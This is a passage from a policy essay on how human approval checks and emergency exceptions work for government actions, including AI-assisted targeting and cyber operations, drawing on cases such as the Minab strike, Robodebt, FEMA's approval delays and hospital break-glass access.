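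Officials have said even less. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an interviewer that the US was still investigating and never targets civilians (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, Donald Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command, which runs the war, submitted an investigation report in April, and that the command has kept it since. One US official defended the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

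Leaks have partly filled the gap. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Michigan Public (2026) noted that Hegseth had sharply reduced the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such strikes. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejects the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions.

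Minab seems to be a clear case of many hands, involving an outdated database, a system that recommended targets from it, officers who should have verified them and commanders in a hurry. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders are fairly clearly responsible under Thompson's test, because they had a warning and chose to go ahead. The main obstacle to assigning blame is that the military has withheld the evidence. It is also unclear whether another approver would have saved the school. An approver who saw the same old record would probably have signed too, though one with a recent satellite image and the authority to refuse might not have.

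Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the AI checks targets against separate sources, such as public maps, but would help much less if it only rereads the same database.

### Robodebt, with the records open

Australia's Robodebt scandal shows what an inquiry with full access can find. From 2015 the government used automated data-matching to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The method, which was simple arithmetic rather than AI, spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. This created a debt for months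 when they had earned nothing.

The law required officials to use the income people actually received each fortnight. By the time the government stopped relying on income averaging in late 2019, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out their warning. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. One department was in charge of the law and another ran the scheme, so each could easily treat the scheme's legality as the other's concern. Cabinet's approval brought several other powerful people into the decision, but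 none of them knew about the warning.

The commission could compel witnesses and documents, which let it work out who had known what. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The involvement of so many people delayed blame for years but didn't make it impossible. The people who received false debts had to live with that delay, which is a strong reason to record each official's part in a decision when it is made.

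### Keeping each approver responsible

**One named officer** could answer for the whole decision, even if others also sign. Falk and Szech recommend that organizations assign responsibility to individuals, but their experiments compare groups with people acting alone and don't test a group with one accountable member. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides more direct evidence. Students in the study made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. For government AI, the named officer needs to see the evidence and be able to stop the action, or they will only be there to take the blame.

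**Giving each approver a different question** removes the excuse that someone else will check. One officer might use recent images to confirm that a building matches its description in the file, while a lawyer decides whether the attack would be legal. There seems to be little direct evidence for this design. It also leaves only one person checking for each error, and that person would have to miss only 4% of cases to do as well as two independent reviewers who each miss 20%. Everyone might also answer their own question correctly without noticing that the plan as a whole is wrong, so this remedy works best together with a named officer. Two people should probably still check for the mistake that would do the most harm.

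Written reasons help investigators afterwards and may also make approvers think harder. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have to justify a choice they have already made tend to produce excuses instead. So approvers should write their reasons before they vote, knowing that an outside reviewer may read them. AI makes this remedy weaker because an approver can have a model write a convincing justification in seconds. A short answer about a specific piece of evidence would be harder to fake than a page of general reasoning.

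**Approving without seeing the others' answers** has mixed support. In a second experiment, Falk and Szech gave people a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a children's cancer charity. Alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3% kept it when everyone chose at once and 72.1% when they chose in turn and could see earlier choices. The difference between the two group versions wasn't statistically significant. Once one person had kept the money, almost everyone after them did too. But the first selfish choice decided the outcome in that experiment, which a first yes doesn't do when everyone must agree. The hospital evidence is closer to joint approval. The second nurse usually knew what to expect, which suggests that hiding the first answer is worth trying.

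An agency can test which of these remedies works for its own staff. Bunn recommends learning from exercises in which mock attackers test a guard force, but warns that guards behave differently when they know they are being tested. For an approval system, testers could mix invented abusive requests with real ones, block the invented ones from taking effect, and count how many are approved with one approver, with two, and with two who can't see each other's answers.

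## What waiting for approval costs in a crisis

An urgent action can do good only for a limited time. If approvers take longer than that to respond, the check fails, because a late approval works like a refusal, however carefully they read the request.

Missile defense, the subject of a hypothetical that the Pentagon reportedly put to Anthropic, leaves seconds or at most minutes to respond, as does automated cyber defense. Governments have hours to respond to floods and intrusions into their networks, and usually days for sanctions and troop movements. That time has to cover both the approval and the action itself. If people stranded by a flood can hold out for 30 hours and a rescue team needs 20 hours to drive there, officials have ten hours to approve the rescue.

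Average response times can mislead when an action has to wait for the last approval. Suppose each approver takes ten minutes on average, the chance that one still hasn't answered after t minutes is e^(−t/10), and all approvals must arrive within 30 minutes. The table shows how often the last one would come too late.

| Approvers who must all agree | Asked at the same time | Asked one after another |
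|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 42% |

With three approvers, asking everyone at once instead of one after another prevents two-thirds of the late decisions. Offices often pass requests up a chain anyway, so that senior people read only what junior people have cleared.

### One official and a thousand requests

On June 11, 2025, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, barred her department from awarding any contract or grant above $100,000 without her personal approval. She aimed to cut wasteful spending. Her department includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which routinely spends far more than that on a single contract.

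Early on July 4, floodwaters in central Texas rose more than 23 feet in under an hour. The floods killed 138 people. In the past, FEMA would have moved search and rescue teams closer to the disaster before the state asked for them, but its officials now needed Noem's approval first. She gave it on July 7, more than 72 hours after the flooding began, according to *FEMA's response to Texas flood slowed by Noem's cost controls*, by Cohen and Williams of CNN. Texas also had to wait for her to approve a contract before it could get the aerial images it had requested for the search.

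The department replied that Noem hadn't needed to authorize FEMA's teams at first, because it was using its other search and rescue teams. A Texas official told Cohen and Williams that the state was dealing with FEMA as it always did and had plenty of its own capacity.

It is hard to say whether the delay caused any deaths. Many of the victims probably died before a distant team could have reached them under any rule. CNN later reported that a team from Nevada drove for about 20 hours, arrived on Wednesday and began field work on July 11, four days after Noem's approval. If she had approved the deployment on the first morning and the team had moved at the same pace, it would have started on about July 8. FEMA's old practice of moving teams early could have saved more time than faster approval, and it does little harm if the state doesn't need them. So the rule probably did the most damage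 where it required approval just to prepare.

The evidence of harm is clearer for FEMA's phone lines. A request to renew a call center contract reached the department on July 3, the day before the flood, and Noem approved it on July 10. Between July 6 and July 10, FEMA reportedly answered 15,000 of the 55,000 calls it received from disaster survivors, or about 27%. The department said it had responded urgently to every call.

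These dates come from an internal list of FEMA spending requests that whistleblowers gave to the Senate Homeland Security Committee minority staff. The staff reviewed 1,062 requests, mostly made between June and September 8, 2025, and counted 1,034 as delayed or still pending. Noem had approved about 13% of the total, which took three weeks on average on top of the reviews FEMA already required. Requests related to the Texas floods took 12 days.

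The staff work for Democratic senators, and some of the pending requests may have been only a few days old. But the three-week average leaves out requests that were still waiting, so the typical delay may have been longer. Some cases are also hard to excuse. FEMA wanted an answer by August 14 on a request to pay for crisis counseling in Kentucky, after storms that killed at least 24 people, and still had none on September 8.

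Noem's spokeswoman said the secretary reviewed all contracts within 24 hours, although Noem's memo allowed at least five days. In December Noem told a House committee that FEMA was deploying resources twice as fast as its historical average. Donald Trump fired her in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on April 1, about a week after taking office. About $2.2 billion in disaster money was then waiting for approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). The department said Mullin had re-evaluated the process to serve taxpayers efficiently.

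Hamilton expected a single decision-maker to bring speed, but here a single official was the bottleneck. The 1,062 requests came in over roughly 89 days, or about 12 a day from FEMA alone. At half an hour each, they would have taken Noem six hours a day, weekends included, while she also ran immigration enforcement and airport security. Before the rule, contracting officers reviewed certain smaller requests, and FEMA approved projects above $1 million itself and notified the department, Congress and the White House. Under that system, fewer people could stop a request by not answering, even though more people knew about the spending.

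Hamilton wanted one person in charge, which doesn't require that person to sign every contract. Having one person in charge makes delegation easier, because nobody else has to agree to it, but a busy official may still not delegate. This rule stayed in place for nearly ten months and changed only after a new secretary took over.

The rule also gave staff a reason to avoid it. After it took effect, the number of the department's contracts worth $99,999 reportedly rose sharply, and one agency signed a $99,999.99 contract with Palantir. Making everyone wait for one person's approval also makes access to that person valuable. Noem reportedly sped up more than $11 million in funding for a historic pier in Florida after a major donor contacted her.

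### Cyber operations before and after delegation

The complaint about military cyber operations was that too many people had to agree to them. Barack Obama set the rules in 2012 in a secret order known as PPD-20, which Edward Snowden's leaks made public a year later. The order, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, retaliation against the United States or serious damage to foreign policy. The government also generally needed consent from the countries where it expected the effects to occur. A separate procedure covered imminent attacks that left no time to ask the president.

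According to a description cited in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022), PPD-20 required consensus among agencies that included the Defense and State Departments. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, later described the approval process he inherited as "frozen solid". In August 2018, Trump replaced PPD-20 with NSPM-13, which remains classified. It reportedly allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for urgent operations. The secretary can then make decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council.

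The best-known evidence on the effect of this change comes from one unnamed senior defense official. Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, quotes the official on the eight to ten years under the old process: "I can count on less than two fingers the number of operations conducted." The official said the military had conducted "many more" since mid-August 2018.

Chesney, a law professor, thought the first figure seemed implausibly low, because Cyber Command was already known to be operating against the Islamic State. He suggested the official may have counted that whole campaign as one approval. The second figure isn't given as a number. Many of the new operations also collected intelligence or prepared for later action without disrupting anything.

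The military also adopted a doctrine that favored confronting adversaries in foreign networks, and Congress clarified the military's legal authority to do so. Both changes would probably have increased the number of operations even under the approval process that NSPM-13 replaced. A Cyber Command general said that the new process still required "very close coordination" with other agencies, so it may not have removed as much consultation as its supporters or critics thought.

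Even a reliable count wouldn't show whether the extra operations were worth conducting. A White House official quoted in WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* called the new process much quicker than the one under PPD-20. Defenders of PPD-20 valued its consultations because they made officials consider all the possible effects of an attack. Secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to compare the harm from operations that came too late with the harm from those a slower process would have stopped.

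Joe Biden's administration restored some consultation in 2022. Previously, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why or informing the White House. A revision announced in May required the Pentagon to give its reasons to both the State Department and the White House. By November the Pentagon had kept most of its delegated power, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. In return, the White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance, and agencies could raise objections through a documented dispute process.

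Supporters of delegation pointed to Cyber Command's quick work against Russian operations in Ukraine, and one outside expert said that the State Department had been slow to give its approval in the past. But cutting out the State Department could also cause delays. Cyber operations often run through privately owned equipment in other countries, and the original NSPM-13 largely prevented the department from informing those countries, which CyberScoop reports slowed operations. Consulting the department may take time in Washington but help get a foreign government to cooperate.

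In August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a program that lets vetted private companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. The program's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. Neither may approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

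The rule is less clear about whether each operation needs both signatures. One clause says that "the Program Executive Directors" must give written approval. Another lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other director. Under that clause, the second director must be consulted but might not have a veto. *License to Hack?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the rule as requiring approval from directors at both departments.

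The signatures may not take the most time. Officials also have to check that an operation won't interfere with the State, Treasury and Defense Departments or the intelligence agencies. If it targets an American, they must get any court order the law requires. The public text sets no deadline for these decisions, though the program must use automation where appropriate. Delay should usually do less harm here than during an attack, because a fraud ring that has operated for months will often still be there next week. The directors must send the White House a first report by February 2027, which would be more useful if it included how long approvals took and how many came too late.

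### A parliament that voted in 157 minutes

Cross-branch checks can be much faster than in either of these American examples. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on December 3, 2024. According to *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024), the National Assembly voted to revoke it 157 minutes later, and martial law formally ended at about 4:30 a.m.

All 190 Assembly members present voted to lift martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korean President Yoon declares martial law*. The motion needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 votes, so it would have passed without those 18. The constitution then requires the president to comply, as The Korea Times (2025) explains.

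The procedure was quick because the members had only one yes-or-no question to answer and did not need the agreement of a second chamber or a president's signature. The US Congress lost a similar power over national emergencies in *Chadha*.

The vote also came after the president had acted. If South Korea had really been under attack, the army could have responded at once, and the Assembly could have left martial law in place. Approval has to come before the threat does its damage, but a legislature with the power to cancel has until the government's own action would do irreversible damage.

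The Assembly barely had time to vote. OPB's *South Korea's lawmakers vote to lift president's martial law declaration* (2024) describes soldiers trying to enter the building while protesters and lawmakers' aides tried to block them. If the soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 lawmakers who voted, the motion would have failed. Some commanders refused orders that night, which slowed the operation. Machines that obeyed every order might have sealed the building long before 1 a.m. Remote voting would make the Assembly harder to shut out, but only if the president couldn't also cut the connection. If AI makes an executive's forces faster and more obedient, a power to cancel has to become faster too, or it will stop working.

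### Why emergency workers stop to check

Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, disputes that officials need to be free of rules in a crisis. He describes two nurses who hurried in to give his daughter a blood transfusion while she was in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other from the chart, then they swapped and read them again. Emergency staff know that delay can kill, but they take time for such routines because people under pressure panic, or fixate on one danger and miss another. A rehearsed routine also saves them from working out who does what. Holmes cites hospitals in Michigan where a five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in intensive care by two-thirds within three months.

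Holmes then separates urgent threats from new ones. When there is no time to consult anyone, responders need fixed commands they have practiced, such as always washing their hands. A new threat that will last for years, such as nuclear terrorism, leaves plenty of time to think. For such threats, he recommends rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He accuses defenders of unchecked executive power of treating every new threat as urgent.

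This is a good argument for some checks, but not for every approval rule. Both nurses were in the room, their check took seconds, and they could get a definite answer from the bag and chart. Noem's rule had none of these features. It required a second opinion from a distant official in cases that needed a practiced routine. The nurses' routine may also protect patients less than it appears to, since the Australian study of hospital drug checks found that the second nurse rarely checked independently.

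The argument is weakest for a threat that is both urgent and new, such as the first cyberattack run entirely by AI. Nobody has practiced a response, and there is no time for a second opinion. Holmes accepts that some emergencies call for a mixture of rules and discretion, but this leaves open who should have the discretion when a response is needed within seconds.

Fixed rules remain useful with AI because, although the system doesn't panic as a nurse might, the officers supervising it still can. In the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. A rule as strict as a hospital's hand-washing rule would have kept the software from releasing a target until somebody had checked it against a recent image. The check would have taken some time, but a building can usually still be struck an hour later.

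### Approving before the crisis

Officials can also give approval in advance. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), senior officials review autonomous weapons before the military develops and deploys them, unless a weapon is exempt. Such a review can take months without delaying anyone in battle, but the system may change afterwards. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, to keep up with advances in AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). A model can change several times in a year, so an approval should probably lapse whenever a significant update changes what the system can do.

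Lin makes a similar proposal for cyber operations. He thinks it makes little sense to send every operation to the president, because most have minor effects, but he wants the government to say more clearly which ones the Pentagon may approve alone. He thinks the president should have to explicitly approve any operation that could affect an adversary's nuclear command systems. An operation against satellites usually wouldn't need that approval unless it also affected those systems.

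Approval in advance also gives reviewers more time for the remaining requests. If an agency makes 12 requests a day and ten fall within limits that officials have already set, those ten can go ahead immediately and the reviewer has only two to read. But nobody checks the ten for problems that officials didn't anticipate, and a dishonest requester will try to make an abusive request fit the limits. The $99,999 contracts show the risk of relying on a single number. Limits on the target, effect, duration and total number of actions would be harder to get around, especially if someone examined a random sample afterwards.

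AI could shorten the wait for requests that still need a person. A reviewer who works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each request, 50 minutes reading and ten deciding, can finish eight a day. If 12 arrive each day, her backlog grows by four a day. If an AI summary cuts the reading to five minutes, she can finish 32 a day and clear the backlog, but she may miss whatever the summary leaves out.

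AI does little to resolve real disagreement, and a better summary doesn't help if the official never opens it. AI also can't make human approval fast enough when a decision is needed within seconds. An AI reviewer could answer that quickly, but officials would then be delegating the approval to it and would need to limit its authority as carefully as they would a general's. Crowell & Moring warns that autonomous cyber tools will soon outpace human oversight and could go beyond what officials approved.

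It often helps to separate the urgent parts of an action from those that can wait. In Rozenshtein's story about an attack on the power grid, officials could approve in advance purely defensive steps such as blocking the attacker's traffic and isolating the affected equipment. These steps take effect at once and are fairly easy to reverse. If they contain the attack, a person has time to decide whether to order the counterattack on the foreign military's networks.

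## Emergency exceptions that let officials act first

Approval in advance covers only the emergencies officials foresaw. For others, a law can include an emergency exception that lets an official act without the usual approval and answer for it afterwards. Engineers call this break-glass access, after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm.

An emergency exception has seven parts: who may use it, what they must find first, what it permits, who is told, when it ends, who reviews it, and what happens if the reviewer disagrees with the official. A law that omits one part can lose the benefit of the rest. For instance, if the exception never ends, the official has little reason to seek ordinary approval.

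### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals have the most experience with this design, because a record system that locks out a doctor at the wrong moment can cost a patient's life. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, notes that most safety-critical systems deny access in case of doubt, whereas hospital systems allow it. The details vary, but the procedure usually has five steps:

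1. The software blocks a clinician who has no recorded part in the patient's care, and displays a warning.
2. The clinician gives a reason and may have to enter a password again.
3. The software opens the record, often only one part of it and for a limited time.
4. It logs the access and may send an alert to a supervisor.
5. Somebody checks later whether the reason was true.

Newer designs enforce the limits in step 3 more strictly. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), the clinician's software receives a signed digital token that specifies which data it may open and until when, and a separate controller enforces both limits. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) covers emergency access for staff who repair computer systems. It recommends that emergency accounts have no permanent permissions, since an attacker who steals such an account would get them too. It also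 recommends that several people approve each emergency use. That may suit an outage lasting hours, but staff can no longer act before getting approval.

### When the exception becomes routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. They found that staff used the system's access exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs were also too large, and the stated reasons too vague, to audit for misuse.

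Hystad reports figures from Rostad's 2009 doctoral thesis, which probably come from the same research. In one month, staff at eight hospitals used a general exception 54,096 times, or in 17% of all record views. They used a separate mechanism for true emergencies only 67 times.

The figure of 54,096 may be too low. Hystad puts the 67 emergencies at 0.07% of views, but if 54,096 is 17% of views, then 67 is only 0.02%. Both numbers would make more sense as counts of patient records, out of about 100,000. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. If that is the same study, staff must have used the exception at least 54,096 times, and probably more.

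At this volume, review stops working. If checking one use takes five minutes, checking all 67 emergency uses would take less than six hours, but checking 54,096 uses would take about 4,500 hours a month, the work of 28 full-time reviewers. A hospital could check a random sample of 500 instead. But if 20 of the 54,096 uses were snooping, the sample would have only a 17% chance of including any of them, so staff who knew this would have little fear of being caught.

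The reasons staff enter are often of limited help to reviewers. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of the exception made no conscious choice among the reasons on the menu, according to a project that Hystad cites. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, studied a hospital in Porto, where Portuguese law restricts who may read genetic reports. One frequent user gave urgency as the reason for 134 of 137 accesses. These claims may all have been true, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the log.

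The Porto data also suggest that the ordinary rule was wrong. Between May 2009 and December 2012, 91% of the attempts to open genetic reports came from staff outside the authorized group. Of those who went ahead and typed their own reason, about half wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. A hospital should probably let such doctors open these reports without using an exception. Reviewers would then have fewer cases to read, and the remaining ones would be more unusual.

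Staff outside the group gave up 45% of their attempts after seeing the warning. Some were presumably curious, but others may have needed the report. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys on this problem. In one, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once not read information they should have read, because their access could be traced. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. An official who expects hostile review may likewise hesitate to stop a real attack.

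Software can make a large log easier to review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes that software find an innocent explanation for each access, so that people need to examine only the unexplained ones. Its example is a Michigan health system with over 4 million log entries in one week. A pilot project in Oslo scored about 7.3 million accesses for unusual patterns, found 150 with especially high scores, and passed 29 of those to managers. Software review would suit government AI, which can generate far more log entries than any hospital, but it would miss an abuser whose requests look ordinary.

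Quick feedback also seems to reduce repeat violations. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened records without permission. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive a warning email the same night. The email didn't punish anyone, but it showed that somebody was reading the log. Only about 2% of those who received it opened records without permission again, compared with 40% of the others.

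Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, found that hospital trusts did not systematically check their employees' access to records. In two of the four trusts it examined, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. At another Norwegian hospital, staff complained that the emergency exception was cumbersome, and the hospital gave them wider ordinary access than it had planned. An exception that is too hard to use can also weaken the ordinary rule.

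### Five legal versions

Laws on surveillance, weapons and war contain similar exceptions. The table compares five of them. FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the Wiretap Act covers criminal investigations.

| Exception | Who may act first | Required finding | What must follow | If the reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA | The attorney general or a senior deputy | There is no time to get a court order, but the facts would justify one | Tell a judge at once and apply within 7 days | Surveillance ends, and the government generally can't use what it collected |
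| Wiretap Act | Officers whom senior prosecutors designate | Danger to life, or a conspiracy involving national security or organized crime, with no time to get an order | Apply within 48 hours | Interception ends, courts exclude the evidence, and a judge has the target notified |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(3), on live facial recognition | Police | Urgency made it impossible to ask first | Apply within 24 hours | Police stop at once and delete the data and results |
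| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary of defense | "Urgent military need" | Notify Congress within 30 days | Nobody outside the Pentagon can refuse |
| German law on sending troops abroad | The federal government | A danger that allows no delay, or a rescue that public debate would put at risk | Inform parliament and seek its approval without delay | The troops withdraw |

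FISA's exception has the most complete safeguards, partly because a senior official must make the finding and a judge hears of it immediately. But officials have complained that it is slow. In 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance by pointing out that emergency surveillance under FISA couldn't begin until lawyers at two agencies, and then Gonzales himself, were satisfied that the case met the law's requirements. In 2008 Congress extended the deadline for applying to the court from 72 hours to seven days, which gave the lawyers more time after surveillance began but didn't reduce the work they had to do first. The exception is in the permanent part of FISA, so it doesn't depend on Congress renewing section 702.

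The European rule has applied since February 2025, in countries whose own law permits police to use live facial recognition. Police may use it only to find certain victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or a serious threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The European Commission's *Recital 35* describes urgency strictly, as a situation that makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to ask for authorization beforehand. Police must also explain why they didn't apply earlier, which makes it harder for them to create the urgency by waiting. If authorization is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by Prighter, a data-protection firm. Discarding the data can't undo an arrest, and officers may still remember the people they saw.

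The Pentagon's waiver is much weaker. War on the Rocks explains that in an urgent case the deputy secretary can waive most of the directive's senior review, which some weapons otherwise face twice. The legal review still applies. The directive sets no end date for a waiver and doesn't require anyone to examine the decision later. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

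Congress added one safeguard in December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) requires the secretary of defense to give the defense committees the reason for each waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so it will still apply after the update that Donald Trump ordered in June 2026.

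Requiring notice to Congress about waivers won't help if the Pentagon decides that a weapon never needed the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no program met the criteria or officials had granted waivers, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A narrow definition would exempt a weapon without a waiver, so Congress would receive no notice.

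Germany's rule covers military operations that end before parliament can vote on them. In February 2011, armed German soldiers flew to Libya and evacuated 132 people, 22 of them German. The government did not seek parliament's approval, even afterwards, and the Green members of parliament sued. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government, ruling that it may act alone when danger is imminent and needn't ask for a vote once the operation is over. But the government must then promptly give parliament a full account, and the court can review whether the danger really left no time for a vote beforehand.

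Most emergency uses of AI will, like the Libyan flight, be over before a judge or legislator can begin reviewing them. An order to stop then achieves nothing, and excluding evidence matters only if the government wants to prosecute someone. The reviewer therefore needs other powers, such as the power to order repairs or compensation, or to suspend the system's authority to act first.

### Breaking the law openly

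The law professor Oren Gross would rather not write such exceptions into law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that legal emergency powers tend to outlast the crisis and change what people consider normal, and that a court that approves an extreme measure makes the next one easier to defend. In his view, an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a disaster may break the law, but must admit it publicly. The public then decides, mostly through its representatives, whether to punish the act or ratify it, for example through a pardon, a decision not to prosecute, or a law that protects the official from lawsuits.

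Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. While Congress was out of session, he enlarged the army without congressional authority and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. He explained himself to Congress in July. Congress approved his military orders in August but didn't pass a law on habeas corpus until 1863.

Gross relies on uncertainty to restrain officials. They can't know beforehand whether the public will forgive them, so they should break the law only when the stakes are very high. The restraint is roughly the punishment multiplied by the chance that the public won't forgive them. For a ten-year prison sentence, the expected punishment is five years if officials put that chance at 50%, but only six months if they put it at 5%.

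Critics reply that ratification comes too easily. Legislators who vote soon after a crisis are frightened too, the act is already done, and the people it harmed may be few and unpopular. In 2008 Congress gave retroactive immunity to the telephone companies that had helped with Bush's warrantless surveillance. Gross could answer that this case didn't meet his main condition, since the public learned of the program from the press and the administration insisted that it was legal. But a president has little reason to confess if Congress will forgive a secret violation anyway. Congress doesn't always ratify, though. In 1952 Harry Truman told Congress that he had seized the steel mills and invited it to act, but it never approved the seizure.

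Gross's scheme fits government AI badly because it needs a person who risks something by breaking the law. An AI agent risks nothing, and presidents now have broad immunity for official acts. If an agency builds its AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, as O'Keefe and his co-authors recommend, the system would also refuse the rare illegal act that the public would later have approved. People could still carry out the act themselves if the agency kept enough trained staff. Otherwise the agency would need an override, and a legal override is the kind of exception Gross wanted to avoid. The agency could keep part of his idea by requiring a named official to take responsibility for each override, give up any promise of immunity, and explain the decision publicly.

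### Who decides that there is an emergency

Every version in the table requires somebody to find that the situation is urgent. In the United States, the president often makes that finding, and courts rarely question it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 doesn't define "emergency", and an emergency is hard to end once the president has declared it.

*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the most notorious example of judicial deference. The Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area from which the army had excluded Japanese Americans. It accepted the army's claim that there was no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. In 1983 a federal judge threw out the conviction because the government had withheld evidence that contradicted the army's case. The justices had relied on evidence selected by the executive. This is a serious problem for Posner and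 Vermeule's argument that courts should defer to the executive because it knows more.

Courts do more when the question before them is legal rather than factual. Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes argued in 2004 that American courts in wartime mostly ask whether Congress supported what the president did, and seldom judge for themselves how great the danger is.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling fits this pattern. In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Court held by 6 to 3 that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's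 *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Roberts reasoned that tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and that Congress had not given the president this power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that presidents have long regulated imports through tariffs.

The majority didn't have to decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were emergencies. It limited what the president could do after declaring an emergency, but left him free to declare one. A list of permitted actions is therefore a safer limit in an AI law than a careful definition of "emergency", because judges are much more willing to enforce the list.

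The case also shows how late such a limit can take effect. The first of these tariffs began in February 2025, and the government had collected over $130 billion by the time of the ruling a year later. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another statute within hours. That statute, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows tariffs of at most 15% for 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. So the president could still act fast, but within a cap and a time limit that the first law lacked. The law professor Bruce Ackerman would go further and require a larger legislative majority each time emergency powers are renewed.

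AI could make the finding of urgency even harder to question. Courts would defer to an official who had deferred to a model, and perhaps nobody would have looked at the evidence. Even an unbiased model could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten are attacks that can't wait for approval. If it correctly flags 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other events, it would flag about 110 emergencies a year, of which only about ten would be real.

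Whoever controls the threshold controls how many events count as emergencies. An official who wanted to use the exception more often could loosen it until the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, which would add about 400 emergencies a year without any false statement to a court. The law should therefore require someone outside the agency to approve the threshold and any change to it.

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both had to agree, they would raise about one false alarm a year and still detect almost ten real emergencies. Two detectors from the same developer would probably do worse.

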